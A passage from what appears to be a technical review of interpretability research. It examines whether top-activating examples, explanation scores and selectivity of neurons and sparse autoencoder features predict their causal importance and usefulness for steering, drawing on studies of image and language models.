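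On 10,000 held-out images, the SigLIP version had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN. Some of this advantage comes from scoring with a related SigLIP model. With a different scoring model, the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.17. A formula with several concepts also has more freedom to fit the activations than a single label does, so the better fit comes with a somewhat more complex explanation.

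Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each unit's activation with the predicted one and checked how well this preserved the network's loss on each image. Perfect predictions would score 1, and always predicting the unit's mean would score 0. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and the older methods at most 0.02. Similarly, OpenAI had found that most explanations of language model neurons scored close to 0 when tested this way on random text.

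Using the whole range of activations improves the descriptions, but even the improved descriptions reproduce little of what the units do. Oikarinen and Weng think a large part of the problem is that many neurons have no simple explanation, although they also attribute some of it to flaws in their explanations and the scoring model.

### Are weaker activations harder to understand?

People find a unit's weaker activations harder to predict than its strongest ones. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants the nine images that activate a unit most and the nine that activate it least. Participants then chose which of two new images activates the unit more. When the new images were also extreme examples, they chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

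Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with images that activated the units less strongly, drawn from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell almost to chance when participants saw synthetic images designed to activate the unit instead of real photographs. Participants' accuracy on a unit in the easy test was a poor predictor of how much it fell in the harder ones.

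Part of the drop may be because the two images in a harder pair have more similar activations, which would make the choice difficult even for someone who understood the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues also consider whether the less extreme images belong to a separate behavior of the unit, and reject this because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. But two behaviors can still produce a single peak, for example if snow and dogs activate the unit over overlapping ranges and most images contain neither.

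*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) uses a clustering algorithm to divide a unit's activations into five ranges, then searches for the best label for each range. A label is a logical formula of three concepts joined by "and", "or" or "and not". In the image model ResNet18, one neuron responds to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as its activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

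Earlier work judged that 31% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons over the full range of activations and put the share at about 85%. They caution that these judgments are subjective.

These results all come from image models, and the percentages in the Top Impact table don't apply to SAE features. Setting an activation to zero has no effect where it is already zero. Since the lower half of the images accounts for 23% of a ResNet-50 unit's impact, many of those images must activate the unit at least weakly. But most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of text, according to Paulo and colleagues, so the top 0.2% of tokens would include all of such a feature's activations, even the weak ones. A test on SAE features therefore has to compare strong and weak activations among only the tokens where the feature is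 active.

For about 500 features, Paulo and colleagues compared the scores of explanations written from the top examples, from a random sample of all activating examples, and from a fixed number of examples in each part of the activation range. The test included ten activating passages from each tenth of that range.

Descriptions based on the top examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages but missed more of the activating ones, especially at low activations. They were less accurate on average than the other two kinds. Descriptions based on the whole range also did worse on weak activations, but the decline was smaller. A test that used only the strongest passages would not have shown this difference.

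In one case, the explainer was given the top examples and described a feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. This description scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range of activations showed that the feature is also active on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", and a new description based on them scored 0.93. The feature largely follows a string of letters, but the top examples had made it look more conceptual.

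Sampling examples from the whole activation range can also make the description worse. The description of the meals-and-leftovers feature that scored 0.89 came from its top examples. Examples from the whole range led to a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection. An explainer may fail to find any pattern in a mixture of examples, so a low score for a whole-range description doesn't prove that the weak activations have no pattern.

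### Are weak activations just noise?

A defender of top examples can reply that weak activations aren't part of a unit's meaning. When a network stores more features than it has neurons, their directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) calls this interference. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, an activation of 10 along the first produces an activation of 1 along the second, but a description of the second feature shouldn't have to mention the first.

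La Rosa and colleagues found some support for this view. In ResNet18, 93% of the labels for the lowest activation range were generic, such as "black or blue or grey", compared with 37% in the second-lowest range and at most 1% in the upper three. The algorithm also returned generic labels like these for untrained networks.

Their scoring metric nevertheless gave its best scores to the lowest range, whose labels have almost no content. The metric divides the area where the activation and the label overlap by the total area that either covers. The average score was 0.27 for the lowest range and 0.09 for the highest. Large areas overlap by chance, so two unrelated regions that each cover 40% of an image would score 0.16/0.64, or 0.25.

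But activations without a clear meaning can still affect the output. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the lowest range of activations, 9.7% of the network's predictions changed. Masking any of the other four ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the strongest 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, about as many as masking an entire lower range, so strong activations have more effect per activation.

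Neither this test nor Top Impact shows whether the weak activations help. A changed prediction may be better or worse, and Top Impact ignores the sign of the impact. Suppose a unit helps on each of its top 100 images, with an impact of 7.7. On the other 49,900, its impact is 1, helping on half and hurting on the other half. Its Top Impact for the top 100 is $770/50{,}670$, or 1.52%, which matches the ResNet-50 average. Yet all of its net benefit comes from those 100 images. Researchers would have to report the signed impact for each activation range to distinguish this case from one where weak activations are useful.

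The evidence from language models is mixed. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a feature's strongest activations commonly have a clear focus and its weaker ones are noisier. One feature is most active on text about nuclear weapons and less active on text about international conflict in general. Another is most active on text about the Space Shuttle, and only some of its weaker examples are about spacecraft. The first feature's weaker activations look more like a broader version of the same topic than like interference.

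*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that different concepts produced distinct, roughly bell-shaped distributions of activation within the same neuron in transformer language models. If the activations were pure noise, they would not differ by concept in this way. Still, a range that corresponds to a concept may have little effect on the output.

### When a feature misses text that fits

When a unit activates weakly, its description may not fit the text. Conversely, a feature can stay inactive on text that looks just like its activating examples. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's *sensitivity* as the share of similar text that activates it.

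Standard scores can be high even when sensitivity is low. Suppose one passage in a thousand is about watermelons, and a feature is active on half of those and nowhere else. The description "watermelons" fits every activating passage and only about one in 2,000 of the others, so its detection score is above 0.999, even though the feature's sensitivity is only 0.5.

To measure a feature's sensitivity, Tian and colleagues collected 15 texts that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They did not give it a description of the feature, so a bad description could not lower the result.

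They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the matching texts. Of these 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24.

People judged 62 of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of text that did activate the feature.

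One known cause is *feature absorption*. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because the SAE has a separate feature for algebra, and training rewards the SAE for using fewer features at once. The model may still represent the passage as mathematical, but someone who studies only the mathematics feature would miss that.

Average sensitivity was lower for larger SAEs, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000. But Paulo and colleagues found that SAEs with more features get higher explanation scores. A researcher who chose an SAE by its explanation score could therefore end up with features that more often fail to activate on text they seem to describe.

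These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded any with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and any that often became inactive when they shortened the text. This removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% from the million-feature ones. They acknowledge that this filtering may favor simple features.

The rare features they excluded may be less reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero. When a text was reworded without changing its meaning, some features with clear top examples were no longer active. These were mostly rare features whose activations had been close to the cutoff.

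## Are the neurons that are easiest to explain less important?

Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether the units that are easiest to explain matter less to the network. They have mostly studied image classifiers, and have found both positive and negative correlations between how easy a unit is to explain and how important it is. The sign depends on the network's task, on the concepts available for describing its units, and on whether importance means an effect on overall performance or on one class of input. There is little direct evidence from language models.

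### Cat neurons and confusing neurons

The dispute began with neurons that are active on one class of image, such as cats. They are easy to describe, and researchers had often used them to illustrate what a network has learned. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, asked whether they are also important. They measured how closely a unit follows a single class with a *selectivity index*,

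$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one. A unit with a mean activation of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5.

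Morcos and colleagues then ablated one unit at a time, setting it to zero, and recorded how much the loss on test images changed. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of ablating it was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, ablating highly selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, concluded that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones.

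But selective units could be no more important than others without being less important. If selectivity and importance are unrelated, a plain average over units doesn't overstate how much of the network researchers understand. Only the CIFAR-10 network had the negative correlation that the critics' argument depends on, and some of that may come from pooling the layers. In this network, selectivity rises with depth while ablation does less damage in later layers, so pooling could produce a negative correlation even if no single layer had one. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and later layers had none.

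A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much the plain mean and the importance-weighted mean differ. It uses only the order of the units, but the difference depends on the covariance, which a few very important units can dominate.

The selectivity index also misses some units that are easy to explain. A unit that responds to wheels is easy to describe, but it scores low on the index because cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested selectivity for such features. They still suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, and that methods based on studying these units may be misleading. One reason was that batch normalization, a common training technique that rescales activations, made units less selective and networks more robust to ablation.

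### Overall accuracy and single classes

Later in 2018, Zhou, Sun and colleagues argued in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall performance does not show what selective units do. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

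A network can lose a lot of accuracy on one class while its overall accuracy barely changes. Every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops. A 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

With 365 classes, the worst-hit class will show some damage by chance. Suppose an ablation changes whether the network is right on 5% of images, with gains and losses equally likely. With 200 test images per class, the worst-hit class would lose about 5 points of accuracy. Chance therefore can't easily explain losses of more than 10 points for over half the units. Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions in the same layer, and this did less damage to the worst-hit class than ablating units did.

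They then compared several properties of each unit with both kinds of damage. More class-selective units did less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the class they affected most. *Concept alignment* showed the same pattern, though more weakly for single classes. It measures how well the image areas where a unit is strongly active match the areas that people have labeled with a concept such as "bed", so it is closer to an explanation score than class selectivity is. In this network, then, the units that are easiest to explain are less important for overall accuracy but more important for accuracy on the worst-affected class.

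However, the result for the worst-affected class partly follows from arithmetic. Suppose that ablating either of two units lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 points, which is 36.5 points summed over the 365 classes. If one unit is unselective and the damage is spread evenly, each class loses 0.1 points. If the other is selective and affects only one class, that class loses all 36.5 points, even though both units contribute equally to the network's overall accuracy.

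Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, were less impressed by the correlation, which Zhou and colleagues had called particularly strong. They put it at about 0.22. A rank correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank. They also pointed out that some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, while many were unimportant.

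But a description of a unit can help to predict which class the unit matters for, even when it's a poor guide to how much the unit matters. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which class's accuracy would fall most when a unit was ablated, given only how well the unit aligned with each concept. In two networks it had not been trained on, the classifier picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of the units.

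### Training networks to be less selective

Ablating a single unit may have little effect if other units do the same job. In an earlier study by Amjad and colleagues, selective units seemed no more important than others when ablated one at a time, but ablating units in groups suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed selectivity during training. They added a term to the loss:

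$$L = L_{\text{classification}} - \alpha\,\overline{SI},$$

where $\overline{SI}$ is the mean selectivity index, averaged within each layer and then across layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. Training networks with different values of $\alpha$ gave these results when they penalized it:

| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
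| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | Fell by 0.5 points |

Rewarding selectivity made all three networks worse. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward tested significantly lowered accuracy, and a strong one reduced it to about 25%.

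The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective combinations. These were also less selective in the penalized networks, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the penalty made little difference. So the penalty mostly removed selectivity instead of moving it to combinations of units.

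This is good evidence that image classifiers can do without much class selectivity. It is weaker evidence that selective units are unimportant in a normally trained network, because a network trained under a penalty may solve the task differently.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn selective neurons if they don't need them. They measured selectivity while training ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. In the first three of the network's four main blocks of layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and then fell over the next few. It stayed high in the last block.

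Penalizing selectivity in the first three blocks from the start of training made the network significantly less accurate. When the penalty began after one epoch or later, the network was almost as accurate as without it. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers of trained networks are left over from the start of training, when they were useful. They speculate that these neurons provide crude shortcuts while the network is still close to linear.

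They also ablated growing numbers of units in the trained networks, either in random order or starting with the most selective. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random in the first three blocks, but more in the last block. Because this test removes many units together, it is less likely than single ablations to miss the importance of units that duplicate each other's function.

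A likely reason for the reversal is that the last block has to separate the classes, so class names describe its units well. Earlier blocks detect things such as edges, textures and parts of objects, which class names describe poorly. A different vocabulary might change the result for early layers. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which ablating units that were highly selective for edge orientation hurt accuracy more than ablating less selective ones. "A vertical edge" is at least as simple a description as "a cat", so these results don't support a general rule that simple units matter less.

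### Better explanations and accuracy

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, directly measured how well explanations fit. They described each neuron with a logical formula, such as "(water or river) and not blue", and scored the formula with the overlap ratio that La Rosa and colleagues later used, counting pixels for images and whole inputs for text. For each neuron, they then calculated the network's accuracy on all the inputs that activate it.

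The scene classification experiment used the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. The correlation between explanation score and accuracy was 0.31, so the network tended to be more accurate when a well-explained unit was active.

Their other task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Here the correlation was −0.60, meaning the network tended to be less accurate when a well-explained neuron was active.

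Mu and Andreas attribute the difference to the concepts in their formulas. The scene concepts were mostly objects, object parts and types of scene, which are relevant to recognizing a place. The concepts for the language task were individual words, parts of speech and the proportion of words the two sentences share. Judging whether one sentence follows from another usually takes more than this, so a neuron that such simple formulas describe well is probably following a shortcut.

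For example, one neuron is active when the second sentence contains "nobody", a word that usually goes with contradiction in the training data. Its formula scored 0.465, while typical scores for single concepts in the scene network were around 0.06. Mu and Andreas took a pair in which a sentence about three women preparing a meal implies the second sentence, "The ladies are cooking". They changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which might or might not be true given the first. The network wrongly classified the pair as a contradiction.

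In the scene network, the positive correlation grew as the formulas became longer, while in the language network, the negative correlation was strongest when Mu and Andreas allowed only short formulas. Longer formulas can describe neurons that do something more complicated than follow a shortcut, so those neurons no longer get low scores just because the vocabulary is too limited.

These correlations don't measure importance, though they are often relevant to the debate about it. A network's accuracy while a neuron is active is different from the effect of removing that neuron. If bedrooms are easy to recognize, accuracy will be high whenever a bed unit is active, even if that unit has no effect on the network's output.

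The network may be less accurate when the "nobody" neuron is active because that neuron has a strong effect. It is in the last hidden layer, so its weights show directly how it affects each answer. When active, it raises the network's score for contradiction and lowers the scores for the two other answers. Ablating it might change many answers and make the network more accurate. It would then count as important if importance means how much the output changes, but as harmful if importance means contribution to accuracy. The correlation of −0.60 is therefore compatible with well-explained neurons being the most influential in the network.

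The experiment with "Nobody but the ladies" doesn't settle this either, because adding a word to the input affects every neuron that responds to that word, not just the one with the explanation.

### Do explanations pick out neurons with an effect?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues intervened on neurons in GPT-2 XL to test whether OpenAI's 2023 explanations can be used to find the neurons that carry a particular concept.

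Suppose the model completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". The researchers run it on the same sentence with another country, record the activations of some chosen neurons, and copy them into the run on Canada. If these neurons carry information about the country, the model should now give the other country's capital. The neurons' score is the share of sentence pairs in which the output changes as expected.

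The tests covered numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together account for about 27% of OpenAI's explanations. For each task, Huang and colleagues chose neurons in three ways: at random, by their GPT-4 explanations and explanation scores, and by how closely their activations tracked words for the concept. They varied the share of neurons they replaced from 1% to 100%.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about the same effect as random ones. The exception was number neurons, which did better than random neurons but much worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

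Inaccurate explanations are a more likely reason for this than explainable neurons doing nothing. Huang and colleagues checked 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on only 64% of the test text that matched its explanation, and only half of the text that activated it matched the explanation. Anyone who uses such explanations to choose neurons for a concept will include many that don't track it and miss many that do.

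The neurons that actually tracked a concept had a substantial effect on tasks involving that concept. This suggests that neurons tend to matter more when a concept describes them well, at least for such tasks. But the comparison is biased toward neurons chosen by activation, because Huang and colleagues chose them using activations on the test inputs. They also didn't compare high-scoring neurons in general with low-scoring ones, which would test the complaint directly.

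They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior as expected. The effects came from groups of neurons, often hundreds. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos had already used the disputes over selectivity to argue that researchers should study properties that exist across neurons as well as those of individual neurons.

### Recent evidence from language models

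Few studies measure both how interpretable individual neurons in a language model are and what ablating them does. Even in 2025 and 2026, researchers seem to have published little work correlating explanation scores with ablation effects across a model's neurons.

Leavitt and Morcos review two older studies with conflicting results. Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that ablating a well-known neuron that tracks whether a product review is positive or negative had mixed effects on performance.

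The closest recent evidence comes from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which examines which neurons a model needs to add two numbers. The model got 80% of the problems right when only roughly 1% of its neurons were left active and the rest were fixed at their average activations. The study then fitted the inputs of these 4,587 active neurons with a formula made of periodic functions of the two numbers. The formula fitted better for neurons with a larger effect on the answer.

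In this case, the more important neurons were easier to explain. But the result covers only one task and only neurons that the researchers had already selected for their importance, and it concerns a mathematical formula rather than verbal descriptions. The pattern may also just reflect how much a neuron's input varies with the numbers being added. A neuron whose input varies a lot can have a large effect on the answer, and any random noise will be small compared with that variation, which makes the fit look better.

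Other recent results offer less support for inferring a neuron's role from when it is active. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identifies 27,122 neurons whose activations differ between literary and AI-generated text. Removing them often improved the literary quality of the model's writing, the opposite of what a description such as "active on literary prose" would suggest.

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking neurons inside a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. The first ranks neurons by how much their activation reveals about whether a text is network-related or ordinary, and the second by how much the probability of the correct answer falls when a neuron is set to zero. The rankings can differ, since a neuron may contain information that the rest of the model doesn't use for that answer.

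Researchers have also compared whole models, as Leavitt and Morcos did with image classifiers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which models did better with fewer neurons devoted to a single concept, and another in which models with more of these neurons had greater capacity. The survey calls the question unsettled.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) compared six vision transformers in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, using the SAE features that mattered most for classifying a set of 559 images. People saw examples of what activates a feature, then clicked where they thought it would be active in a new image. The models' median scores ranged from 71 to 86, where chance is 50, so many important features were at least partly understandable. Colin and colleagues did not test unimportant features for comparison.

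Interpretability and performance were not significantly correlated across the six models. The rank correlation between classification accuracy and people's clicks was −0.48. With so few models, however, a correlation would need a magnitude above about 0.8 to be significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a real relationship. And a relationship across models wouldn't show which units matter within any one of them.

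Measurement error makes the missing test for language-model neurons harder to run. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured importance on two halves of the same data. The rank correlation between the halves was only 0.059 for single neurons, compared with 0.78 for groups of about 100. If the true correlation between detection scores and importance were −0.5, the noise in detection scores from a single draw of passages would shrink it to about −0.21. The noise in single-neuron importance would shrink it further, to about −0.05.

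## Do the well-explained features of sparse autoencoders affect what a model does?

Much recent work on language models uses SAE features instead of neurons. Researchers often test a feature by *steering*, or raising or lowering its activation and checking how the model's output changes. These experiments show that a good description of when a feature is active can be a poor predictor of how the feature affects the output. They don't show that well-explained features matter less than others, because none of the main studies compares explanation scores with ablation effects across a large sample of features.

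### What activates a feature and what it causes

In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The text that activates it has no simple pattern. The feature is active where the next word is likely to be about reputation, so a scorer could predict its activation only by doing the model's own task of predicting the next word. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Paulo and colleagues call this an *output feature*, meaning that its effect on the output is easy to describe. Its explanation would score poorly on the usual metrics, although "promotes words about reputation" is a short and accurate description of what it does.

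Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, describe the opposite case, a feature that is active on tokens such as "primary" and scores 0.82 on their measure of how well a feature captures a pattern in the input. When they turned it up strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". They call this an *input feature*, and it is no use for steering. It may still be important to the model, because making "school" more likely after "primary" may well reduce the model's loss. Across many features, they found that features rarely have both a strong input role and a strong output role, and that the two roles tend to appear in different layers.

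Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, compared the two roles in 250 features of Gemma 2 2B. A language model wrote one description of what activates each feature and another of which words become more likely when the feature is turned up. It tested both descriptions and revised them for up to ten rounds. For 215 features, both descriptions passed, and Liu and colleagues compared their meanings:

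| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features | Example: active on | Example: makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No clear connection | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

For most features, a description of the input doesn't fully describe the effect. Many of the mismatches are mild, though. For example, a feature that responds to tourism could be expected to promote the names of resorts. There is also no sign in the sample that features with clear inputs tend to have obscure effects, since at least 86% of the features with a passing input description also had a passing output description. These tests don't measure how large the effects are.

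### Scoring a description of an effect

Paulo and colleagues use *intervention scoring* to test descriptions such as "promotes words about reputation". They show a language model ten prompts, along with the tokens whose probability rises most when the feature is turned up, and it writes a short description $z$. The model under study then continues 30 other prompts, once normally and once with the feature turned up. Finally, a scorer reads each continuation and calculates how probable the description is, given that text. The score is the average increase in log probability:

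$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\log p(z\mid i)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\log p(z\mid g)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $g$ is a normal continuation and $i$ is a continuation produced under the intervention. Suppose the scorer assigns "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after the normal continuation and 0.02 after the altered one. The prompt then contributes $\log 20$, or about 3. A description unrelated to the feature's effect should score about 0.

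Almost any feature would do well on this test if researchers turned it up far enough. The model would produce the same few words after every prompt, and those words would be easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions of equal strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities $p$ and the altered ones $p_I$:

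$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p_I(t\mid x)}\Big].$$

The divergence is 0 if the intervention changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. For each feature, the researchers searched for a setting that brought the divergence to within about 10% of a chosen target.

Descriptions of real SAE features scored higher than descriptions of features from a random SAE or descriptions assigned to the wrong features, which suggests that the method measures something real. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues also found a slight negative correlation between features' intervention scores and their fuzzing scores. Features with poor descriptions of their inputs tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. There was little correlation in early layers, where all the intervention scores were low. There was also little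 in the last layer, but it is unclear why.

The negative correlation concerns how easy a feature's effect is to describe, not how large it is, so it doesn't show that well-explained features do less. The procedure fixes the strength of the effect, turning up a feature that normally changes very little until its effect is as large as the others'. This removes the differences in size that the complaint is about. The two scores also apply to different descriptions, one of the feature's input and one of its output. The result does suggest that some features with low fuzzing scores have a clear function that activation-based descriptions miss.

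Later work has kept the fixed steering strength. In the output test in *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model receives a feature's description and three sets of texts, and has to pick the set generated by steering that feature. The other two sets come from steering random features.

### Do SAEs with better explanations steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs' explanation scores with their usefulness for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token, out of roughly 16,000.

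An SAE's interpretability score is the average accuracy, over 100 random features, of a language model that reads a feature's description and predicts which of 14 passages activate it. To measure steering, Wang and colleagues added the feature's direction $v_f$ to the model's activations,

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, m_f\, v_f,$$

where $m_f$ sets the scale, for example the feature's maximum activation, and $\alpha$ is the steering factor. They tried six factors on five instructions and used the best one on five others. A language model rated each resulting text 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the described concept ($C$), whether it was still relevant to the instruction ($I$) and whether it was fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

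$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or 0 if any rating is 0.

Average scores were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. The lowest possible score above 0 is 1, which a text gets when all three ratings are 1, so at least 83% of the steered texts must have scored 0. Most of these features, which were chosen without regard to their effects, were therefore nearly useless for steering.

Wang and colleagues compared the two scores using Kendall's rank correlation. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of SAE pairs that the two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation across all 90 SAEs was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs.

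They then tested whether interpretability still correlates with steering among the features that steer best. For each feature, they multiplied its activation by ten after a neutral opening ("From my experience,") and recorded the change in the log probability of the most likely next token. They selected features with large changes in either direction and measured steering again. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. The correlation fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero.

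| SAEs compared | Correlation before selection | Correlation after selection |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| About 50 features active per token | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| About 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Each row below the first compares only 15 SAEs, and the only significant correlations in the table are the first two before selection. Among SAEs of equal sparsity, the average correlation before selection was 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Sparsity may therefore explain some of the overall correlation, because it directly affects the interpretability test. Ten of the 14 test passages are random windows of 21 tokens. If activations are spread evenly, such a window activates the average feature about 6% of the time in the sparsest SAEs and about 66% of the time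 in the densest, so answering "no" for every random window is nearly always right for the sparse SAEs and usually wrong for the dense ones.

Wang and colleagues call interpretability "at best irrelevant and potentially detrimental" among the features that steer best. Their comparison doesn't support such a strong conclusion. After selection, the steering score comes from the selected features, but the interpretability score is still the average over the SAE's original sample, so the comparison doesn't show whether the selected features themselves are well explained. They also tried several selections for each SAE, some with no more than five features, and kept the one that steered best. Steering scores from so few features are noisy, and noise pulls a correlation toward zero.

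The suggestion that interpretability may be harmful has weak support too. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved its steering score, which was also too small to distinguish from zero. Measuring improvement as a percentage can by itself make the correlation negative if more interpretable SAEs start out steering slightly better, because the same absolute gain is a smaller percentage of a higher starting score.

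None of these figures compares features within one SAE. More interpretable SAEs could steer better on average even if the easily described features in each were the worst at steering. Steering usefulness also differs from causal importance. The judge looks for the concept in the feature's activation-based description, so a feature with a powerful effect of another kind scores 0. A good steering feature might also rarely be active in ordinary use, so ablating it would hardly change the average loss. The results don't cover other uses of SAEs, such as tracing circuits or detecting unsafe behavior.

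The best way to choose features for steering is also unsettled. Arad and colleagues' *output score* measures whether turning a feature up makes its associated tokens more likely. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, selecting features by this score raised the average steering score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.233. Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of selection on 500 concepts in the same model, but with a different layer and different SAEs. Their own method, in which a language model judges a feature from its input and output descriptions, did 23% better than no selection and 31% better than the output score, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no selection.

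### Two features for "green"

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, compared features whose descriptions are almost the same in *Circuits Updates*. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that is trained to reproduce what a model's layers compute. The researchers asked a model for the color of grass in one word. Two of the features active on this prompt, A and B, seem to be about green. Both have top examples from code that mentions the color, and both directly promote tokens for "green". Suppressing Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing Feature A had no effect.

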